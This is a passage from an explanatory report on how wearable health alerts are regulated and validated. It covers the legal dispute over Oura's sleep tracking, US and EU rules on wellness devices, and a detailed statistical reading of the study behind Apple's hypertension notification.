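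Inferring sleep stages from other signals is not deceptive in itself. Whether it is depends on how well the inference works. The complaint calls the 53% result a coin flip, but random guessing among four stages would be right only 25% of the time. A fairer comparison is a device that always answers "light sleep", which would be right about half the time because light sleep takes up about half of a typical night. By that standard 53% is poor and 79% is respectable. The two figures may come from different kinds of people or versions of the software. They may also measure different things, since a ring can be very good at telling sleep from waking and still confuse the stages.

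Shawn Collins, a consumer protection lawyer quoted by MedCity News, thinks the case may depend on whether peer-reviewed studies support the 95% claim. Collins also points out that Oura states on its website that the ring is less accurate than a laboratory study, which may be why the complaint focuses on how hard the disclaimer is to find. No court has yet decided whether Oura's claims were misleading.

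Such suits can proceed without proof of harm to health. In an earlier case over Fitbit's sleep tracking, the plaintiffs argued that they had paid extra for a feature that didn't work as advertised. Manatt's *Fitbit Can’t Put Sleep-Tracking Claims to Bed* reports that the judge refused to dismiss this theory before trial. SGI Europe reports that Oura's filing for its share sale lists litigation over its accuracy claims among the risks to the business.

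These controls work only after a product is on sale, and only if somebody notices a problem. Surber's lawyers could cite published comparisons with laboratory recordings. If nobody has compared an alert with a reference standard, customers will find it much harder to show that the alert is wrong.

### The European Union

The EU's rules also depend on the product's purpose. The main guidance, which is not legally binding, is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), which representatives of the member states revised in June 2025. Sobande (2025) found no substantive changes in the revision, although it mentions medical device AI for the first time and links it to the AI Act.

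Software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose of its own. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains that this depends almost entirely on the purpose the manufacturer claims, not on how the software works. Sano Labs' *Wellness App vs Medical Device Under EU MDR* quotes an example from the guidance: a smartwatch app that notifies users of irregular heartbeats to detect an arrhythmia is a medical device, even though the watch is an ordinary consumer product.

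The four messages would probably be classified similarly in the EU. The heart rate message has no medical purpose and the sleep apnoea message clearly has one, while the classification of the blood pressure estimate would depend on what the manufacturer says it is for. In 2025 the FDA took the stricter position that a blood pressure estimate is medical by nature, but the 2026 guidance brought the US closer to the EU.

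In the EU, software that counts as a medical device is regulated even if its risk is low, and its risk helps decide which class of rules applies. In the US, by contrast, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk products, such as an app with the message that healthy sleep may help someone live well with diabetes.

### Arguments for and against the 2026 change

Supporters of the change argue that the old position made the wellness exemption meaningless. Karow (2026), a consultant to medical device companies, points out in *WHOOP, There It Is* that weight is as closely associated with obesity as blood pressure is with hypertension, yet anyone can buy bathroom scales that the FDA has not reviewed. Karow also sees little harm in people with hypertension getting a rough idea of their blood pressure, since a warning sign would probably lead them to proper testing. FDA Commissioner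 Marty Makary has said that products "simply providing information" do not need FDA regulation.

The argument is strongest for readings that are too high, because a wearer can check them with a cuff. It is weaker for readings that are too low, because someone with hypertension whose band shows 118/76 every morning has no warning sign to follow up and usually no symptoms. The comparison with scales is also imperfect, because scales measure weight directly, while an optical band infers blood pressure from other signals.

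The change may also weaken the incentive to collect clinical evidence. In 2025 the FDA cleared Apple's hypertension feature and Aktiia's blood pressure monitor. A competitor can now display blood pressure without clearance if it avoids medical claims. Only the cleared companies can tell wearers that they may have hypertension, but many buyers may not notice the difference.

On the other hand, companies might have left useful features out of their products if every estimate needed clearance. The change would do more good if companies had to publish their validation results, including how large the errors are in people with high blood pressure. Buyers could then compare products, and the FDA could still leave low-risk ones alone.

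Karow notes that the guidance does not settle whether a wellness product may use colour coding, which the FDA had held against WHOOP, and offers companies little help with designing alerts. A wearer can learn from a green, yellow and orange gauge that a reading is abnormal, even if the product never uses the word.

### AI features

Rules that depend on wording are especially hard to apply to a language model. A company can check a fixed set of alerts before release, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time. If a wearer asks about a restless night and the chatbot suggests sleep apnoea, the product has named a disease, even if its standard alerts never do.

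The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2026 guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products. Developers and consumers therefore can't always tell whether the AI analysis that comes with a wearable falls under the wellness policy. Similar questions arose when an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health.

A developer can test how often its chatbot makes claims it may not make without clinical validation. The developer can ask the chatbot many questions that invite a diagnosis, such as "Why is my heart rate so high at night?", and count the answers that name a disease, call a reading abnormal or recommend treatment. This test needs no clinician labels because it checks only what the chatbot says, not whether the advice is correct.

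## What evidence does a clinical claim need?

A company that wants its alert to name a condition needs clinical validation, which usually takes one large study, called the pivotal study, that compares the alert with a reference standard. Companies run cheaper checks first so that they can find problems such as a faulty sensor before paying for a study of 2,000 people.

### The steps before the pivotal study

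Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, divided evaluation into the three steps named in the title. Bakker, Barge and colleagues (2025), in *V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability*, added usability validation, which tests whether people can use and understand the product.

| Step | Question | Example for a watch |
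|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the sensor record what physically happens? | Shake the accelerometer at a known acceleration |
| Analytical validation | Does the algorithm turn the signal into the right bodily quantity? | Compare the watch's heart rate with an ECG |
| Usability validation | Can the intended users use and understand the product? | Ask wearers what they would do after an alert |
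| Clinical validation | Does the output identify the condition in the intended users? | Compare hypertension alerts with a blood pressure cuff |

Goldsack and colleagues recommend fixing the pass mark before each test. They also warn against comparing a device with a weak standard. A sleep diary, for example, is a poor standard for a sleep tracker because it records only what someone remembers of the night. Testing each new model against the company's previous one is also risky, because errors build up from one model to the next.

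A product that passes one step can still fail the next. A watch may measure heart rate perfectly and still give no information about blood pressure. Results may also not hold for new users. Goldsack and colleagues give the example of a step counter that works well on college athletes but would probably miscount the steps of someone with nerve damage, even with the same software.

The substitutes for clinician labels fit mostly into the early steps. Injection tests check that the software does what its developers intended, and user agreement gives some evidence of usability. Neither can replace clinical validation.

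Apple's hypertension feature skips part of the sequence because it calculates a risk score, which is not a bodily quantity that anyone can measure another way. Goldsack and colleagues say that a new measure with no reference standard needs stronger evidence of clinical validity. Apple's clinical claim depended almost entirely on the pivotal study.

Usability failures can undermine a good algorithm. Bakker and colleagues describe a Parkinson's disease study in which tremor data was missing for half the participants because they had accidentally switched off a smartwatch permission. With alerts, the harder problem is whether wearers understand what not getting one means. A developer could ask wearers, "You have had no notification for six months. Do you still need a blood pressure check?" and count the wrong answers. Apple ran eight studies of its setup screens and wording, and setup tells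 people that the feature will not notify everyone who has hypertension.

### How Apple built the algorithm and then froze it

The FDA cleared the feature in September 2025. According to Apple's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, the company trained the neural network that describes the pulse waves on unlabelled watch data from over 86,000 people. For the much simpler model that scores the risk, it used data from over 9,800 people with home cuff readings.

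This is a good use of unlabelled data. It probably reduced the number of labels Apple needed to build the algorithm, but not the need for labels to test it. Apple divided the people with labelled data into four groups, with nobody in more than one. It used one group for training, another for choosing between versions and setting the threshold, a third for checks at major stages of development, and the last for testing the finished model.

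Apple then locked the algorithm, making no further changes before the pivotal study, which used new participants. If a team adjusts its threshold after seeing the pivotal results, the study becomes another round of development and its results will look too good.

Apple gave priority to specificity when choosing the threshold, although Goldsack and colleagues suggest that high sensitivity suits screening and high specificity suits diagnosis. Specificity matters here because a feature used by millions of people can produce a huge number of false alerts. Among 10 million wearers without hypertension, each percentage-point drop in specificity adds 100,000 false alerts per 30-day period.

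### Who took part, and what the cuff measured

The pivotal study enrolled 2,229 adults with no previous diagnosis of hypertension, the group the feature is for. If Apple had tested the feature on patients from a hypertension clinic, the results might have looked better, because severe cases are easier to detect.

Apple recruited one group of people without known risk factors and another whose past blood pressure readings or other risk factors suggested they might have hypertension. This produced enough cases to estimate sensitivity, which is calculated only from people who have the condition. The analysis included 585 people with hypertension, giving a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. With 5% prevalence and the same number of participants, there would have been about 93 cases and a margin of about 10 points. The developer of the invented alert would need to recruit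 about 11,500 wearers at random to match Apple's precision.

The reference standard was a blood pressure cuff that participants used at home, not a clinician's label. Averaging 30 days of readings avoids relying on a single reading in a doctor's office, which can be unusually high or low.

Home readings aren't a full diagnosis, though. Current guidelines recommend cuff measurements both in and out of the doctor's office to confirm hypertension, according to University of Utah Health. The study therefore shows how well the watch identifies people whose average home reading is high. Some of them might have had normal office readings, which would have left a doctor to decide what to do.

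### Goals and missing data

Apple set its performance goals in advance. The American documents report that the feature met them but don't give the numbers. The PMDA's *Review Summary* (2026), in which Japan's medical device regulator explains its approval of the feature, gives the goals as a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90%.

These goals are modest. A device that alerted 10% of people at random would have a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 10%, so Apple had to reach three times the sensitivity of random alerts. A feature that just met both goals would have a PPV of 25% in a group where 10% of people have hypertension. Apple's feature had a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%, and the lower ends of the confidence intervals, 37.2% and 90.6%, were also above the goals.

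A study also needs a rule for handling people with too little data. Without one, a company could leave out everyone whose watch performed badly. The Japanese summary is more informative on this too, because it reports people with too little data separately.

| Result from the watch | Hypertension by cuff | No hypertension by cuff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 243 | 100 | 343 |
| No notification | 331 | 1,185 | 1,516 |
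| Too little data | 15 | 68 | 83 |
| Total | 589 | 1,353 | 1,942 |

The sensitivity in this table is 243 ÷ 589, or 41.3%, which counts the 15 people with hypertension and too little data as missed. This is the right choice, because a wearer who gets no alert is no better off if the reason is a lack of data. Excluding them would have raised the sensitivity to 42.3%. The specificity is 1,185 ÷ 1,285, or 92.2%, which excludes the 68 people without hypertension who had too little data. Counting them as correct, since they got no false alert, would have raised it to 92.6%. Apple used the stricter option both times, though neither choice changed the result much.

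The US analysis covered 1,863 people instead of 1,942, mainly because its total leaves out those 68. The remaining difference changes the results by only 0.1 points. The US sensitivity figure probably also counts people with too little data as missed, because it is based on 585 people with hypertension, while the Japanese table has only 574 with enough data.

The table omits another 287 people who enrolled. If 30% of them had hypertension, as in the rest of the study, and the watch had missed every one, sensitivity would be 36%, still above the goal. Specificity would stay above 90% unless about a quarter of the missing people without hypertension had received false alerts. The main result is therefore fairly robust to the missing data.

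However, the exclusions were uneven. Apple's demographic table implies that about 30% of Black participants were missing from the analysis, compared with about 13% of everyone else. The figures for people with the darkest skin tones are similar. These figures may not be exact, because the table's percentages also put more women in the analysis than in the whole study, which is impossible. Apple gives the reasons for exclusion only for the whole group. If the sensor had more trouble getting usable readings through dark skin, the sensitivity figure would not reflect that weakness in the product. The uneven exclusions would matter much less if people were just too busy to use the cuff.

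### Reporting the study

An American study should state what it was aiming for, so that readers don't have to consult a Japanese regulator to find out. STARD-AI, a reporting standard for diagnostic accuracy studies that involve AI, addresses this kind of gap. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025, and the EQUATOR Network lists it in its public register of such standards as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025).

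The standard has 40 items, of which 14 are new for AI and four are revised from older items, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows it. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* says the AI-specific parts cover data sources, labelling, algorithm development, testing on outside data, and fairness. *TRIAGE* reports that papers on diagnostic AI often omit how the team chose the threshold, how it handled missing data, and how results differed between subgroups.

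Apple's public documents do reasonably well on some of these points. They explain in words how Apple chose the threshold, and they give confidence intervals. But they report most subgroup results only as ratios, so a woman of 35 can't find out how often the watch detects hypertension in people like her.

Following STARD-AI helps readers judge a study's evidence, but it does not make that evidence stronger. A company could report clearly that it tested a product on 20 healthy employees, and the product would still have almost no evidence behind it.

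### One sensitivity figure hides large differences

The chance of getting a notification rose steadily with blood pressure:

| Average home reading | People | Share notified |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (below 120/80) | 970 | 4.7% |
| Elevated (120–129, and below 80) | 308 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension (130–134, or 80–84) | 304 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension (135 or more, or 85 or more) | 281 | 53.7% |

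More than half of the 99 false alerts went to the 308 people with elevated blood pressure, who were just below the cut-off. Apple reasonably argues that these people may benefit from talking to a doctor. But the watch missed 70% of people with stage 1 hypertension and nearly half of those with stage 2.

The overall sensitivity of 41.2% is an average that depends on the mix of cases. If 70% of the people with hypertension had been in stage 1, instead of 52%, sensitivity would have been about 37% with the same software. It also depends on the definition of hypertension. If Apple had counted only stage 2 as hypertension, sensitivity would have been 54%, specificity 88% and the PPV 44% instead of 71%. Two products can be compared fairly only if their studies use the same cut-off and a similar mix of cases.

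Sensitivity and specificity also varied with age and body mass index. After adjustment for other factors, including blood pressure, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, while specificity was 1.09 times as high. The pattern was similar for people with a body mass index of 30 or less compared with those above 30.

Apple says its results suggest no clinically meaningful differences by sex, race or skin tone after adjustment, but the study was too small to show this for some groups. Only about 200 participants in the analysis were Asian. Sensitivity was an estimated 42% higher in non-Asian participants than in Asian ones, with a confidence interval from 14% lower to 135% higher. Apple describes the two groups as "on par" because this interval includes zero difference, but it also includes the possibility that the watch is less than half as sensitive for Asian wearers.

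Japan's regulator, the PMDA, approved the feature based on the American study. As a condition of approval, it requires Apple to work with academic societies so that users and health professionals understand what the feature can and cannot do.

### PPV and repeated alerts

Apple reports a PPV of 70.9%, but this applies to a group in which 31.4% of people have hypertension. The same sensitivity and specificity give very different answers elsewhere:

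| Prevalence | Share of notified people with hypertension (PPV) | Share of other people with hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 3% |
| 10% | 37% | 7% |
| 31.4% (the pivotal study) | 71% | 23% |

At 10% prevalence, only about 37% of notified people would have hypertension (0.0412 ÷ (0.0412 + 0.0693)), even though the watch's sensitivity and specificity would be the same as in the study.

The pivotal study also covered only one 30-day period, while people wear a watch for years. Apple therefore ran a two-year study with six separate 30-day periods. Among 187 people without hypertension, adjusted specificity was 86.4% (confidence interval 80.2% to 92.5%). This appears to mean that about 14% of them had at least one false alert over the six periods, compared with 8% in a single period.

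If false alerts occurred at random in each period, about 38% of people would have had at least one by the end. The actual figure was much lower, which suggests that the watch tends to give false alerts to the same people each time, perhaps because their pulse waves resemble those of people with hypertension. Apple also found that most people who had a false alert had it in the first month.

Repeated checks should also catch more true cases, but Apple's summary does not give the long-term sensitivity. At 10% prevalence, the PPV would stay at 37% only if sensitivity rose from 41% to about 73% over six periods. If sensitivity did not rise, the PPV would fall to 25%. Without the long-term figure, nobody outside Apple can calculate the PPV for someone who has worn the watch for a year.

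### What an alert, or no alert, tells the wearer

In a research letter in *JAMA*, Jordana Cohen and colleagues combined Apple's results with data from a national health survey to estimate how an alert changes the chance that an American adult has undiagnosed hypertension.

The calculation uses the likelihood ratios from *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026), which are 5.35 for an alert and 0.64 for no alert. An alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 5.35, the sensitivity divided by the false alert rate (41.2% ÷ 7.7%). Among Hispanic adults, for example, 24% have undiagnosed hypertension, so the odds are 24 to 76, or about 0.32. Multiplying by 5.35 gives 1.69, a probability of 63%. Without an alert, the probability is 17%. For non-Hispanic Black adults, the probability is 36% before any result, 75% after an alert and 26% without one.

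MedTech Dive reports that, overall, about 69% of people who get an alert have hypertension and about 79% of those who don't get one don't have it. These figures imply that about 29% of eligible adults have undiagnosed hypertension. Out of 1,000 eligible adults, the watch would correctly alert about 121 and falsely alert about 54. It would miss about 173, so more people with hypertension would get no alert than would get one.

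An alert is therefore a good reason to check blood pressure with a cuff, but people who get no alert still have reason to check. An adult of 60 or over who has had no alert has a 34% chance of hypertension, more than twice that of the average adult under 30. The University of Pennsylvania, where Cohen works, says that not getting an alert provides little reassurance and could lead to false confidence. University of Utah Health says some people might skip a proper blood pressure check as a result.

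The letter's estimates appear to use the same sensitivity and specificity for every group, although Apple found that both vary with age. Sensitivity and specificity of 50% and 86% in people aged 60 and over, and 34.5% and 93.7% in younger people, would fit Apple's ratios and roughly reproduce its overall results. With these values, the chance that an older person with an alert has hypertension would be about 75% instead of 81%, while the estimate for someone under 30 would hardly change. The letter's conclusion still holds, but its subgroup figures are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest.

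### Notification and diagnosis

The FDA cleared Apple's hypertension feature only to notify people that they should get a proper test, not to diagnose whether they have the condition. The feature's official statement of use says that it does not replace traditional methods of diagnosis, and that "the absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension."

The evidence needed depends on the claim. For 95% of alerts to be right at the prevalence in Apple's study, the watch would need a specificity of about 99% with the same sensitivity. To tell people without an alert that they had only a 5% chance of hypertension, Apple would need a sensitivity of about 89%. The watch falls well short of both figures, and a disclaimer is an appropriate way to deal with that, provided wearers read it.

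The FDA cleared the feature because it was "substantially equivalent" to a product already on the market, Viz HCM, which reads hospital ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Both products flag a possible condition for follow-up, though they otherwise seem very different. Viz HCM has a sensitivity of 68.4% and a specificity of 99.1%, but its PPV is only 13.7% because about one person in 500 has the disease. A PPV this low can be acceptable for a flag if the disease is serious and the next test is safe, but it would be far too low for a diagnosis.

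Heart rhythm notifications need a different reference standard. Hypertension lasts for months, so Apple could compare a 30-day average from the watch with a 30-day average from a cuff. Atrial fibrillation comes and goes, so the best comparison is an ECG recorded at the same moment. In the Apple Heart Study, Perez and colleagues compared Apple's irregular rhythm notification, which the FDA has also cleared, with an ECG patch. Someone has to interpret an ECG, so this kind of study depends on clinicians far more than a cuff study does.

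Physicians may confirm far fewer cases than a device flags. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts*, a Japanese study, analysed 3,820 people with hypertension who used a home ECG monitor over three months. The monitor gave 1,700 of them at least one alert for possible atrial fibrillation. Physicians who read the ECGs confirmed the condition in 220, or 13% of those alerted. About 41% of the people without confirmed atrial fibrillation had at least one alert. The participants were older people who took repeated readings, and the monitor was a different kind of device from a watch, so the figures are weak evidence about Apple's product. They do show that alerts for possible atrial fibrillation can often be wrong, even when the device records an actual ECG.

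### Products that display a blood pressure reading

Apple's feature never displays a blood pressure. A product that displays one claims to measure blood pressure, so it needs evidence of how far its readings are from the true values. The FDA's draft guidance *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (23 January 2026) proposes how to test such products. The draft is not binding and is open to comment, but the FDA says it reflects how it currently reviews these devices.

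The study the FDA recommends is much smaller than Apple's, because measurement errors show up in healthy and ill people alike. For a device meant for adults aged 21 to 50, the FDA recommends at least 85 participants, at least 30% of them women and at least 30% men. It generally recommends another 85 for each special group the product covers, such as people over 50, people with irregular heartbeats, pregnant women or people taking drugs that act on the blood vessels. At least a quarter of participants should come from each of three skin-tone bands.

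For devices that take occasional readings, the reference standard is a person listening with a stethoscope while a cuff deflates. For continuous monitors, it is a sensor inside an artery. The FDA recommends up to three separate tests:

| Test | When the readings take place | A fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Shortly after setup | The device can't measure blood pressure accurately at all |
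| Stability | Midway through and at the end of the period on the label, such as days 14 and 28 | Readings drift over time |
| Change | After blood pressure has moved well away from the setup reading | The device mostly repeats the setup reading |

In each test, the average error should be no more than 5 mmHg in either direction, and the standard deviation of the errors should be below 8 mmHg. A further rule reduces the maximum allowed standard deviation when the average error is larger.

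A program that only repeats its setup reading would pass the static test easily. In the change test, at least 30% of systolic readings should be 15 mmHg or more above the setup value, and at least 30% should be as far below it. If exactly 30% are 15 mmHg above, 30% are 15 mmHg below and the rest are unchanged, the program's errors average zero, but their standard deviation is about 11.6 mmHg, so it fails.

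A device can pass the tests and still give unreliable single readings. If a device has no average error and a standard deviation of just under 8 mmHg, someone whose systolic pressure is 140 will get a reading below 130 about one time in ten. Averaging several readings helps if the errors are independent, but not if the device consistently reads too high or too low for that person.

### Changing the product after clearance

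Software changes too often for a company to run a new pivotal study for every update. Goldsack and colleagues say that a change to the algorithm requires analytical validation again, though a team may be able to run the new version on recordings it already has. For medical devices, US law also allows a company to agree a predetermined change control plan with the FDA, which lists the changes the company may make and the tests each must pass. If an update stays within the plan, the company doesn't need to apply for clearance again.

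Apple's plan allows it to retrain the model, use the pulse signal differently, add demographic inputs such as age, change the rule for sending a notification and reduce the minimum amount of data required. It does not allow the algorithm to keep learning from wearers' data in the field. Apple has to lock each version before release and update the instructions to tell users what has changed.

The plan includes two kinds of test. For most changes, participants wear one watch and provide data every day. For a new watch platform, they wear two watches, one on each wrist, and swap them on day 15 of 30 so that neither watch is always on the better wrist. In both tests the new version must be "non-inferior" to the original release, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. The public summary doesn't give the margin or the number of participants.

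Comparing each version with the original is sensible. If the margin were 3 percentage points of sensitivity and Apple compared each update only with the previous one, five updates could lower sensitivity by 15 points without failing any test. Comparing every update with the original limits the total loss to about 3 points.

Even so, an update could pass the overall test and get worse for some people. If Apple added age as an input, for example, the model could learn to alert older people more readily, because more of them have hypertension. Overall sensitivity might rise while the watch missed more cases in people under 40. Each update therefore needs subgroup results as well as an overall figure.

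### Monitoring after launch

After launch, a company has a lot of alert data but very few reference results. US rules require manufacturers to report harmful events, but a missed case of hypertension would rarely be recognised as one. The share of wearers who get an alert is easier to track. Based on Apple's accuracy and Cohen's prevalence estimates, about 17.5% of eligible wearers should get an alert in their first 30 days.

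If the actual share were 14.4%, the company would know that it differed from what was expected, but not why. Wearers might be healthier than the survey sample, with 20% having hypertension instead of 29%. Or prevalence might be as expected and sensitivity might have fallen to about 30%, Apple's minimum goal. Only reference readings can show which explanation is correct.

Apple could collect some of this evidence. Its Health app lets people record cuff readings after a notification, and Lin says the alert encourages them to monitor their blood pressure at home for seven days. If only notified people take readings, though, the results show the PPV but not how many cases were missed, which is the usual weakness of partial verification. To look for missed cases, Apple could lend cuffs each year to a few hundred randomly chosen wearers without alerts, a small expense for a company of its size.

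### Accuracy and benefit to health

Clinical validation shows how accurate an alert is, but not whether anybody is healthier for having received it. Goldsack and colleagues treat this as a separate question, clinical utility, which covers whether the product improves health or provides useful information for managing a disease.

Apple says that its feature could improve diagnosis rates, quality of life and longevity, but the pivotal study measured none of these. An alert improves health only if wearers check their blood pressure with a cuff, a doctor confirms the result, treatment begins and they keep to it, and people drop out at every stage. Some of the 121 people correctly alerted per 1,000 wearers would have learned about their hypertension at their next routine check anyway.

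False alerts may also lead the 54 people who get them to worry and use up appointments. If one in ten of the 173 missed people put off a cuff check because their watch hadn't alerted them, about 17 would lose a chance of diagnosis. The net effect is probably positive, since many people rarely see a doctor and hypertension is treatable, but this is a guess, because no one has measured it.

A randomised trial could test whether the feature leads to more diagnoses. The company would switch it on for half the participants and leave it off for the rest, who would continue with their usual care. After a year, it would compare the number of new diagnoses in each group and, ideally, everyone's blood pressure. If 6% of people without the feature and 8% of those with it had a new diagnosis, the trial would need about 2,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The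 total, about 5,200, is a little over twice the size of Apple's pivotal study.
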